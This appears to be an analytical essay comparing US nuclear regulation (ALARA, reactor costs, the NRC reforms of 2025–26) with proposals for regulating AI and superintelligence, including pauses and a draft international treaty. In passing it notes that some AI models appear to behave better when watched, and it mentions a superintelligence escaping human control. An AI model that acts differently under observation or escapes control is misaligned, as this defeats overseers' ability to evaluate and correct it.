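The NRC itself now describes something like this in a rule it proposed in July 2026, where it wrote that companies and regulators had often reduced doses "without a reasonable stopping point". Companies had gradually come to be expected to use any available way to cut a dose. Plants differ widely in how much they will spend to prevent a given dose, and most spend well above the NRC's own figure.

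In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), Jack Devanney, an engineer who designs reactors, made the stronger claim that nuclear power can never become cheaper than its competitors if "reasonable" safety spending means whatever a plant can afford. Any saving would then justify a new requirement. A plant that could produce electricity for $40 per megawatt-hour when coal costs $60 could "reasonably" spend another $20 on safety, which would eliminate its price advantage.

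The NRC's estimate is hard to reconcile with this. It expects its proposal, which would abolish ALARA and relax several other requirements, to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. American reactors produce nearly 800 million megawatt-hours a year, so even if all the savings went to power plants, they would come to about one cent per megawatt-hour. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and existing plants cannot recover what they have already spent on concrete. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the change to matter more to designers of new reactors, who could choose their shielding and materials accordingly. Still, if the rule cost $20 per megawatt-hour, the estimated savings should be larger.

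### Is the straight line right?

Experts agree that large doses of radiation cause cancer, but they disagree about doses below roughly 100 mSv, where the evidence is too weak to show any effect directly.

About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (cancers other than blood cancers), according to a national study that the NRC cites. Suppose researchers compare 100,000 people who each received an extra 10 mSv with 100,000 who did not. The model predicts 50 extra deaths on top of 20,000, while chance alone would typically make the groups differ by well over 100. The researchers would need about five million people in each group to detect the effect with any confidence. For 1 mSv, the yearly limit for the public, they would need about 500 million.

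Supporters of the model rely on very large studies and on biology. David Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed nearly 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancer rose by about 52% per 1,000 mSv, and the increase per unit of dose was no smaller among workers who had received less than 100 mSv. In principle, a single particle of radiation can cause DNA damage that later leads to cancer. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis that concluded that a safe threshold, if there is one, is no higher than 10 mSv.

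Opponents of the model reply that cells repair DNA damage, so they should cope better with a dose spread over years than with the same dose received in an instant. Much of what scientists know about radiation and cancer comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, who received their doses in an instant. Raghu Nair and colleagues (2009) studied about 70,000 people in a part of Kerala, India, where the sand is naturally radioactive, and found no excess cancer. The French academies of science and medicine questioned the model in 2005. A few scientists go further and believe that low doses are good for people. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to adopt that view, and it rejected them in 2021 for lack of evidence.

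The Kerala study was too small to rule out the slight effect the model predicts, and the study of workers could not fully account for differences in habits such as smoking. The straight line may therefore be wrong, but using it isn't a technocratic error, because officials had no better-supported model. The strongest evidence for this comes from 2026, when the NRC considered replacing such models on the orders of President Trump, who had declared that they "lack sound scientific basis". The NRC found no alternative that scientists agreed on and kept the straight line.

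ALARA is a better candidate for the diagnosis of expert error. The NRC had published a dollar value for radiation protection, then let companies and inspectors ignore it. It could have corrected this at any time without resolving the scientific questions.

### What made reactors expensive

If regulation strangled nuclear power, it should show up in the cost of building reactors. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). These are some of their results, after inflation:

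| Reactors | Construction began | Average yearly change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States, finished before 1979 | 1967–1972 | +23% |
| United States, finished after 1979 | 1968–1978 | +5% to +10% |
| France | 1971–1991 | +2% to +4% |
| Japan | 1980–2007 | –1% to +1% |
| South Korea | 1989–2008 | –1% |

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the NRC responded with many new requirements, and critics often date the industry's decline from then. Costs rose fastest earlier, however, among reactors that companies started under the AEC, which had a reputation for being too friendly to the industry. Those costs grew 23% a year, a rate that nearly triples them in five years. The AEC was also tightening its rules, partly because a court had ruled in 1971 that it was not taking environmental law seriously, so the timing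 makes it hard to blame the NRC but does not clear regulation of blame.

Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, and their study drew sharp criticism. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler (2017) accused them of choosing data selectively and including early demonstration reactors that are a poor guide to commercial ones. They also objected to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. A reactor with an overnight cost of $4,000 per kilowatt, financed at 8% with the spending spread evenly, costs about $4,900 per kilowatt with interest if construction takes five years and $6,600 if it takes twelve. Overnight costs therefore leave out much of the cost of delay, whether a regulator or a builder caused it.

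Other critics distrusted the South Korean figures, which came from the country's own industry. Fraud may also have contributed to South Korea's savings. In 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, and prosecutors indicted about 100 people. Still, nobody has shown that fraud explains the cost difference between South Korea and the United States, and France also kept its cost increases far smaller than the American ones.

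France and South Korea each had a dominant state-owned utility that repeatedly built the same few designs, while American utilities ordered many designs from many suppliers. Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel found in 2015, using French and American data, that builders learned from earlier reactors only when the same firm had managed the construction of the same model. France and South Korea also followed the international principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, so that principle alone cannot explain why American plants cost so much more.

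In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure the causes of rising costs directly by breaking the costs of American plants into dozens of components. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering services and supervising workers. They attributed about 30% of the rise to safety requirements. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

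That 30% is probably too low. If a safety rule changes halfway through construction, engineers have to redraw plans and crews have to wait, and those hours are counted as soft costs. But the correction would have to be very large for regulation to be the only cause.

Both causes affected two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC took about four years to review the application and granted a licence in 2012. Construction then took more than eleven years and cost over $30 billion, about twice the original estimate. The builders had started with an unfinished design, and their main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. The NRC had contributed to the problems in 2009 by requiring new reactors to withstand the impact of an airliner, which made Westinghouse redesign the building around the reactor.

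Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and companies have completed only the two at Vogtle. For the other 12, cheap natural gas and the expected cost of construction were bigger obstacles than permission. The critics' strongest evidence comes from new kinds of reactor. NuScale said it spent over $500 million and two million hours of work preparing an application for one small design. The NRC certified the design in 2023, but a group of utilities in Utah cancelled the first plant that year because the expected price of its electricity had risen by half.

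Both complaints about the NRC can therefore be partly true. The Davis-Besse plant was earning money, so its owner could tell officials what each week of closure would cost. A new design has no revenue to lose and no customers to complain, so officials hear much less about the cost of delaying it.

### The order to go faster

Congress had already decided that the NRC was too slow. The ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed 88 to 2 in 2024, required the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power.

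Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which accused the NRC of protecting Americans from remote risks while ignoring the downsides of doing so. It gave the agency nine months to propose a "wholesale revision" of its rules and 18 months, until late November 2026, to finish. The NRC must decide on an application for a new reactor within 18 months and on keeping an old one running within a year. The order also required staff cuts and added "facilitating nuclear power" to the NRC's mission. It presented this addition as what Congress had directed, but facilitating an industry is a stronger duty than not limiting it unnecessarily, and is closer to the job that Congress took away from the regulators in 1974.

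The order alleges that slow reviews let the NRC collect more in hourly fees, much as Niskanen would have predicted. But Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the NRC then sets its fees to recover most of that amount, so longer reviews do not automatically give the agency more to spend.

The NRC has moved quickly. In March 2026 it finished a separate set of rules for advanced reactors, more than a year before its legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). It followed in July with a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing, which Patel (2026) describes in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. New rules for hearings, at which opponents can challenge a licence, apply to cases that begin on or after 3 December. They set strict deadlines for the judges, though the NRC dropped a plan to restrict who could represent the public, as National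 Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* explains. An agency that can do all this in 18 months was less ossified by procedure than its critics believed, and had instead lacked a reason to hurry.

The July radiation proposal would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which companies take more precautions as doses get closer to the limit. It would also let companies apply for higher limits for members of the public, and let workers exceed some annual limits if their total over several years stayed within bounds, although Nieh told reporters that the limits themselves "are not changing". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the industry, welcomed the NRC's decision to keep the straight line but said that dropping ALARA would expose people to more radiation to save companies money. The NRC replies that high doses also cost companies money, because they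 have to restrict access and survey the area more often.

Five years earlier, the NRC had defended ALARA against the three petitions on the grounds that it required only reasonable measures. The agency still considers that description accurate but now says that practice had drifted from it. It would probably not have changed the principle without the president's order. Such political direction is legitimate if it stays within the law, and critics can check the NRC's reasons because it published them, including several that count against the president's view of the science.

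Other changes weaken the agency that would do the checking. Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. Bradley Crowell, another commissioner, told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes him and reports that the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs.

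The FedScoop article focuses on a rule from October 2026 that lets companies reuse safety evidence from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has already authorised. This avoids repeating good tests. But the Energy Department promotes nuclear power, and it has already stopped using ALARA. If overworked NRC staff accept its conclusions without much scrutiny, an agency that promotes nuclear power will in effect be regulating it again. The NRC insists that it will still review every application independently, and it added a passage to the final rule confirming that safety standards stay the same.

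In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, the committee will no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research. It will also lose its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives serious objections by 17 December. The committee's chairman supports the change. The NRC expects to save about $390,000 a year, which is very little in return for losing routine outside review.

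Congress seems to want both speed and some openness. In November the House passed one bill that would write the committee's smaller role into law and another that would make the Energy Department publish more about the reactors it authorises (Keith 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*).

It is too early to say whether the reforms have made reactors less safe. Few plants have gone through the new process, and severe accidents are so rare that years without one would prove little. Better early evidence would be how often the NRC rejects or sends back an application, and whether its staff still overrule the Energy Department.

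### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson is to separate the regulator from the department that promotes the industry. Amodei would give CAISI the power to block models, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also helps American companies sell AI abroad. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position until 2012.

Davis-Besse shows why the burden of proof matters. A commerce secretary who had to establish an imminent catastrophic risk before suspending a model under the FRONTIER Act might wait, as the NRC did, while the company held the evidence. A law could instead let the regulator stop a model when the developer has not given reasonable assurance that the model is safe.

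The history of ALARA is a reason not to regulate AI companies only by telling them to make their models as safe as reasonably achievable. Nuclear regulators at least had a unit of harm and a price for avoiding it. An AI regulator has no equivalent of the millisievert, so its inspectors would find it even harder to say when a company had done enough. The regulator could still list the precautions that count as sufficient for each level of model ability, and update the list on a schedule.

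The comparison also fails on timescale. An 18-month review is a small part of the 60 years a reactor design can stay in use, but a company that releases a new AI model every two months could release nine in those 18 months. Slow approval would therefore do more damage in AI, though old models would be less of a problem than old power stations because companies retire them sooner.

Engineers can also calculate how fast fuel heats up and test a pump before they install it, but nobody can yet calculate which abilities a new AI model will have. FirstEnergy's employees misled their inspectors, but the reactor itself worked the same way whether or not anyone was watching. Some AI models appear to behave better when they are watched.

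The largest difference is in how bad an accident can be. After Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident so far, a group of United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Estimates for the whole of Europe are several times higher, mostly because they apply the straight line between dose and risk to tiny doses across a huge population. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. That figure depends on what people would have burned instead, but it would have to be too high by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion that, for nuclear power, false refusals have probably killed more people than false approvals.

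The same may hold for AI systems whose worst failures are limited, such as most medical software. It does not follow for superintelligence, where the possible harm has no such limit and an official's fear of blame could leave her too lax. Nuclear regulators also learned much of what they know from accidents. After Three Mile Island, the NRC could study the damaged reactor, question the operators and change the rules for every other plant. A regulator of superintelligence could not count on being able to learn from an accident and then correct the rules.

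## Whether the risk of a bad regulator is a reason to have none

Some critics think governments would regulate superintelligence so badly that they should not try. Their argument has three premises:

1. A regulator strong enough to govern superintelligence will probably be captured, mistaken or ossified.
2. No design can prevent this.
3. Such a regulator would be worse than none.

If all three premises are true, there should be no such regulator. Few people defend the whole argument, and many who accept one premise reject another.

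### Where the argument comes from

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, comes closest to defending the whole argument. He expects politicians to neglect the risk of a global catastrophe because most of the harm would fall outside their own country and after the next election, which is how he thinks they have treated climate change and public debt. They do care about military power, so he expects them to race for AI weapons while restricting civilian AI, much as they held back nuclear power stations but built nuclear bombs. The EU's AI Act partly fits this prediction because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

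Governments have sometimes dealt with a slow, global danger. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out nearly all the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. But manufacturers were already developing substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support the treaty. Companies that want to build superintelligence have no obvious substitute for it.

Tabarrok also argues that even a successful campaign for regulation can backfire. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which makes US federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. He says the law has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, so it now obstructs projects that would reduce emissions. This overstates the contrast, because the Energy Department had exempted small solar projects since 2011. The same environmental movement also won the Clean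 Air Act. In 1997 the EPA estimated that this law's benefits up to 1990 had been about 40 times its costs. The agency was judging its own work, but even if it overstated the ratio tenfold, the law was well worth having despite its exemption for old power stations.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by the pseudonymous forum author 1a3orn, consists of four short stories about the future. In one, a safety researcher wants to investigate a new model's unexplored abilities, but her manager makes her work on its slight trouble recognising tattooed or pierced faces, because an outdated rule requires a fix before release. In another, a small group cannot get permission to run a harmless experiment on how models work, while big AI companies and arms manufacturers get it by filling in a form. In a third, a frightening film leads the United States to ban most AI work. Researchers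 move abroad, and within four years the danger has returned in countries that care less about safety. In the last, a licensing law outlaws powerful models that anyone can download, and the few companies left selling AI end up dictating policy to the government.

These scenarios are invented, so they cannot show how often such things happen. 1a3orn does not expect all four to come true but would expect to see more than one of the patterns if governments regulated AI heavily. That is close to the first premise. 1a3orn concludes only that people who propose a rule should look for its downsides, not that there should be no regulation.

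Ball accepts the first premise for a single central regulator, though he worries less about AI companies than about groups that could lose business to AI, such as schools, hospitals, lawyers, banks and media companies. If one agency could hold up every advanced model, each of these groups would know where to lobby for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's work. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. He still wants oversight of AI, but from competing private certifiers.

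Many failures of regulators are documented, partly because scholars and journalists study failures more than successes. The same agency can also have both. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Yet US airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. Airlines and manufacturers deserve part of the credit, but it is hard to believe that passengers would have been safer without the agency.

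### Remedies that conflict

The claim that no design can prevent failure is plausible because a remedy for one failure often makes another worse. Fixed terms, for example, protect officials from a president who wants to punish a critic or help a friend. But if those officials are captured or wrong, voters cannot remove them by electing a new president.

Britain eased this conflict for interest rates in 1997. The government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter. An AI law could likewise let elected politicians decide how much risk to accept and independent officials decide which models to stop. But nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe every month as statisticians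 measure inflation, so the officials could miss their target for years without anyone noticing.

Flexible rules are easier to keep up to date but give companies more chances to weaken them. One solution is to let the agency revise the technical details only twice a year. A public-interest group that can afford to follow only two proceedings a year could then contest both, but it would miss ten if the agency revised the details every month. However, the agency might have to wait until June to act on a danger discovered in January, unless it also had an emergency power to make rules stricter.

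Hiring people from AI companies reduces technical mistakes, but these hires may share their old employers' assumptions or hope to return. This trade-off may be less severe than it looks. Ball, who generally doubts that government can regulate AI well, acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited able experts despite the obstacles. An agency can also limit how close its staff get to any one company. The NRC stations inspectors at power plants and moves them on after about seven years, although each move removes someone who knew the plant well.

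A well-designed agency can still run out of money. Ball points out that both parties in Congress supported the controls on AI chips but left the agency that enforces them without enough funding or modern computers. A levy on AI developers would be a steadier source of money, but it would also give the agency a reason to keep those developers in business.

A narrow mandate could help with the lobbying that Ball fears. At a Senate hearing on AI in 2023, one senator asked about royalties for local news and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. A third read out a warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about "the continued existence of humanity" and suggested that Altman might have meant jobs. Tabarrok cites the hearing to show that politicians use fear of AI for their own purposes. If an agency could act only on catastrophic risks, lobbyists would have little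 reason to approach it about royalties, and it could not have ordered 1a3orn's researcher to work on face recognition. But someone else would have to deal with fraud, discrimination and lost jobs.

A regulator could fail under any of these designs, just as courts and hospitals can fail however they are designed. To justify having no regulator, critics need to show that even the best-designed one would leave people worse off than having none.

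### What would happen without a regulator

American courts already provide some control through tort law, which Ball calls the country's default way of governing frontier AI. It can adapt as new harms appear, without legislators having to predict them. But he notes that only about half of the money involved goes to victims, and that most cases end in settlement or dismissal, so courts produce few precedents to guide other companies. He also thinks courts would struggle to say which misuses of a general-purpose intelligence its developer should have foreseen.

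Tort law has a more basic weakness when the harm could be enormous. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and if the harm killed everyone, nobody could sue. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could release a model with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it would refuse to spend $15 billion on a precaution that eliminated the risk.

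Tabarrok has more faith in owners than in politicians. He says a retiring farmer won't exhaust the soil in his last season, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. A share price can similarly give a company reason to consider the distant future, but only as far as it affects shareholders. Suppose rushing a model would add $100 billion to the value of a $1 trillion company, with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The shares would be worth 99% of $1.1 trillion, or $1.089 trillion, so investors who cared only about money would still gain $89 billion.

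Companies can also promise to behave well. American chemical manufacturers adopted a code of good practice, Responsible Care, after a gas leak killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Nuclear companies did better after the Three Mile Island accident, when they founded an institute whose inspectors grade every American plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributed the institute's success partly to the companies' fear that one more accident could ruin them all, and partly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could step in when a company ignored the institute. The White House Accord has no agency that can step in when a company ignores it.

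Having no AI regulator would not keep governments out of AI, as the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic showed. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay asked how a lack of regulation would stop governments from working on AI themselves. The military race Tabarrok fears could happen with or without a civilian regulator, so it is a reason not to have one only if the regulator would make the race worse.

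Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% with no regulator and 6% with a good one. A bad regulator would have to raise the chance above 10% to make a catastrophe more likely than it would be with no regulator.

| Chance of catastrophe with a bad regulator | A regulator is worth having if its chance of being bad is below |
|---|---|
| 11% | 80% |
| 14% | 50% |
| 30% | 17% |

In the top row, even a regulator with a 75% chance of turning out bad is worth having. Critics therefore have to show that a failed regulator would make a catastrophe much more likely, not just that regulators probably fail. A captured agency that approved everything would leave the risk at about 10%, or somewhat higher if people trusted its approvals and stopped taking precautions.

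### Kokotajlo and Ngo

Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo, who both took the risk of extinction seriously, disagreed about this in the comments on Tabarrok's essay. Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, had recently left OpenAI, where Ngo still worked.

Kokotajlo replied that people who want to regulate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, already know that regulation often goes wrong. "We have to try," he wrote, "because worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed." He had often warned Ngo about regulatory capture and had called it the most likely outcome. He compared regulation to surgery, which often goes badly but still makes sense for a patient who will probably die without it.

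Ngo distrusted this kind of reasoning. If someone is convinced that disaster is nearly certain, the best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case drastic action could ruin a future that would have turned out well. He thought rules strict enough to satisfy the most pessimistic people had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves. They might lead to totalitarian government or put AI development in the hands of officials who were worse than companies at alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He did not know how likely this was.

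If Ngo is right, the bottom row of the table applies, and a regulator would be worth having only if its chance of failure were low. But his two dangers come from different policies. Officials who are bad at alignment would be most dangerous if governments built AGI themselves, as in Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal, a single United Nations project. A halt on all development would avoid that danger but might need more surveillance. Wei Dai, a commenter who said he had arguably lived under totalitarianism, thought AGI itself made it more likely and supported a pause partly for that reason.

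Kokotajlo also said he would be happy with a pause, although he thought AI companies were too powerful to let it happen. He thought some other proposals were better, but more complicated and so easier to corrupt. In particular, he feared that a system of safety tests and required precautions would hold back everyone except the large companies that most needed to be held back.

A plain pause gives lobbyists less to work with. A company can argue for months over what counts as an adequate test, but it is much harder to argue that a training run twice the legal size is within the limit. A pause is most vulnerable to lobbying over its exceptions and when it ends. If a pause cost the industry $500 billion a year, ending it a year early would be worth up to $500 billion, so companies would concentrate their lobbying on the decision to end it. A simple limit can also be wrong or go out of date as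 easily as any other.

### Weak rules as a first step

Kokotajlo's minimum proposal was much milder than a pause. Companies would have to tell the public what their unreleased systems could do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret. They would also have to publish their reasons for believing that each system had the goals they intended. A captured agency could do little harm under these rules, because it could not hide what companies had already made public.

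With such rules in place, a later, stronger regulator would know which companies to watch. If the rules also protected whistleblowers, the public would be more likely to hear about a frightening test result in time to act on it. But campaigners who spend two years on a weak law have less time to win a strong one. Companies may respond with safety plans too vague to constrain them, and legislators may decide they have dealt with the problem.

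Psychologists have tested whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed this research in 1983 and found mixed results, with some studies finding that people became less likely to agree. The studies were also about individuals, not legislatures.

Weak laws have a mixed record as a first step towards strong ones. An American law of 1906 banned mislabelled medicines but did not require manufacturers to show that their medicines were safe. In 1937 a product called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. The FDA could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. The 1906 law had given the agency inspectors and a pretext to act, but Congress did not require evidence of safety until the year after the disaster. Congress also left the weak chemicals law of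 1976 largely unchanged for 40 years. A law that becomes strong only after a disaster would be little help against superintelligence, so weak rules make sense as a first step only if governments are willing to strengthen them before one happens.

### A world body that could stop development

The argument against regulation is strongest when it concerns a body with power over the whole world. Some supporters of a ban think only such a body would work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which objects that a ban by one country alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The paper uses game theory to examine whether a pause goes against a country's interests. A government that expects superintelligence to destroy winners and losers alike has no reason to want to win the race,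 but it also needs to know that others have stopped.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about extinction from AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers agree that an American pause alone would achieve little, perhaps a six-month delay before a Chinese company caught up. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition of as many countries as possible.

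The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) could operate only in monitored facilities. Research that brought superintelligence closer would be illegal. Scher and colleagues dislike the research ban but consider it necessary because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Without the ban, they expect that home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they would not want governments to monitor those.

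Companies would find the main ban hard to weaken, but the American and Chinese governments could easily misuse their powers. The draft lets either country's inspectors withhold approval and does not specify what grounds they need, so China could block an American medical model, or the United States could block a Brazilian one, for commercial reasons. Other countries could suggest amendments, but only the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could adopt them.

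The Council would also need consensus to inspect a suspected site. Either of the two countries could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its spies.

If those spies reported a secret project, the treaty would let a country use sabotage or military force as a last resort. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the Council could veto any finding against itself. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. A similar mistake about a Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues reply that countries will act in their own defence whatever a treaty allows, and that clear rules make misuse less likely.

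The limit of 10^24 FLOP might also be wrong. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and they chose a low limit because they consider one that is too high far more dangerous than one that is too low. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limit immediately, which is much faster than most national procedures allow. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it, so either government could block any lasting change, whether the limit had become too loose or too strict.

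Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian government. Officials would track chips, interview researchers and keep records of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, so the surveillance could be narrow at first. They argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled the first obedient superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, might gain unlimited power. This is a serious answer to Ngo, but it depends on the research ban working. If research continued until dangerous AI could run on a home computer, governments would be tempted to monitor far more people.

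### Errors that nobody can undo

Some mistakes by an AI regulator would be much easier to correct than others.

| Mistake | What the regulator could do later |
|---|---|
| Delays a harmless model | Approve it, though users have lost the months of waiting |
| Approves a harmful model that runs only on its developer's computers | Order the developer to switch it off |
| Approves a harmful model that anyone can download | Very little, because people keep their copies |
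| Approves a superintelligence that escapes human control | Probably nothing |
| Bans superintelligence for too long | Lift the ban, if the governments behind it agree |

The treaty could make a mistaken ban hard to reverse, even though a ban looks like the safer mistake because people would still be alive to correct it. The treaty would have no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to last for decades. Members would hold a review conference every three years but would not have to vote on whether to continue. A country that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender its advanced chips, and other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

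The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that someone who cares equally about all the people who might ever live should accept almost any delay for safety. If civilisation could last a billion years, one percent of its future is 10 million years. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction or a similar disaster by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

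That supports a very long ban, but not an endless one. Bostrom puts any permanent and drastic limit on humanity's potential in the same category of disaster as extinction, and a permanent ban might qualify. Suppose a ban would reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 3%. If a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction, the ban is worth having only if the chance that it never ends is below about 7%. A treaty with no end date is still unlikely to last for ever. A permanent ban would probably require a world government that nobody could overthrow, so on this view Ngo's fear of totalitarianism matters more than the wording of the treaty.

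The answer changes for someone who cares only about people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers this narrower view and, like Kokotajlo, compares the choice to surgery. But for Bostrom the risky operation is building superintelligence, and the disease is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing ageing. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

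(1 – *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the limit would fall to 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When waiting makes the launch safer, Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is a few years, and longer only if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

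The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a similar calculation in his discussion with Kokotajlo. About 0.7% of people die each year, so a one-year pause has to reduce the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for those alive today. Kokotajlo thought a year's pause just as AGI arrived would reduce it by at least ten points. Barnett put the whole risk at not much more than 10% and doubted that any policy could reduce it by that much.

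Suppose an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and ten years of research would reduce this to 5%. Launching now gives each person an 80% chance of a very long life. With Barnett's death rate, 93% of people survive the ten-year wait and 95% of those survive the launch, so waiting raises the chance to 89%. After a 50-year wait, however, the chance would be at most 70%, even if research had removed the risk completely. People who care mainly about those now alive can therefore support a pause of several years and still oppose the decades-long one that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

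Olle Häggström, the critic of Anthropic's 14-day wait, rejects Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to criticism by saying that the view he analysed is only one part of a complete moral judgement and that he would not endorse it on its own. The calculation also leaves out consent, though an 80-year-old might accept a 20% risk that her granddaughter would refuse.

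On both views, the value of a ban depends on what people learn while it lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) weighs the risk still ahead against the risk of waiting, since existing systems can cause harm in the meantime. Suppose the risk ahead is 10% and a month of research removes a twentieth of it, or half a percentage point. Waiting that month is worthwhile if it adds less than half a point of risk. As research succeeds, less risk remains to be removed, so eventually the pause should end.

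A badly designed ban could prevent that research. In 1a3orn's story about the film, scientists use the pause to study weak systems and learn almost nothing that helps with strong ones. The treaty would allow exceptions for safety tests, but either the United States or China could veto them. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of success and agree on methods that work for superintelligence. If the ban stops researchers from studying advanced models, they may never meet that condition. A sunset clause would prevent an endless ban, but it would also let either government end the ban by refusing to renew it, even if nobody yet knew how to build superintelligence safely.
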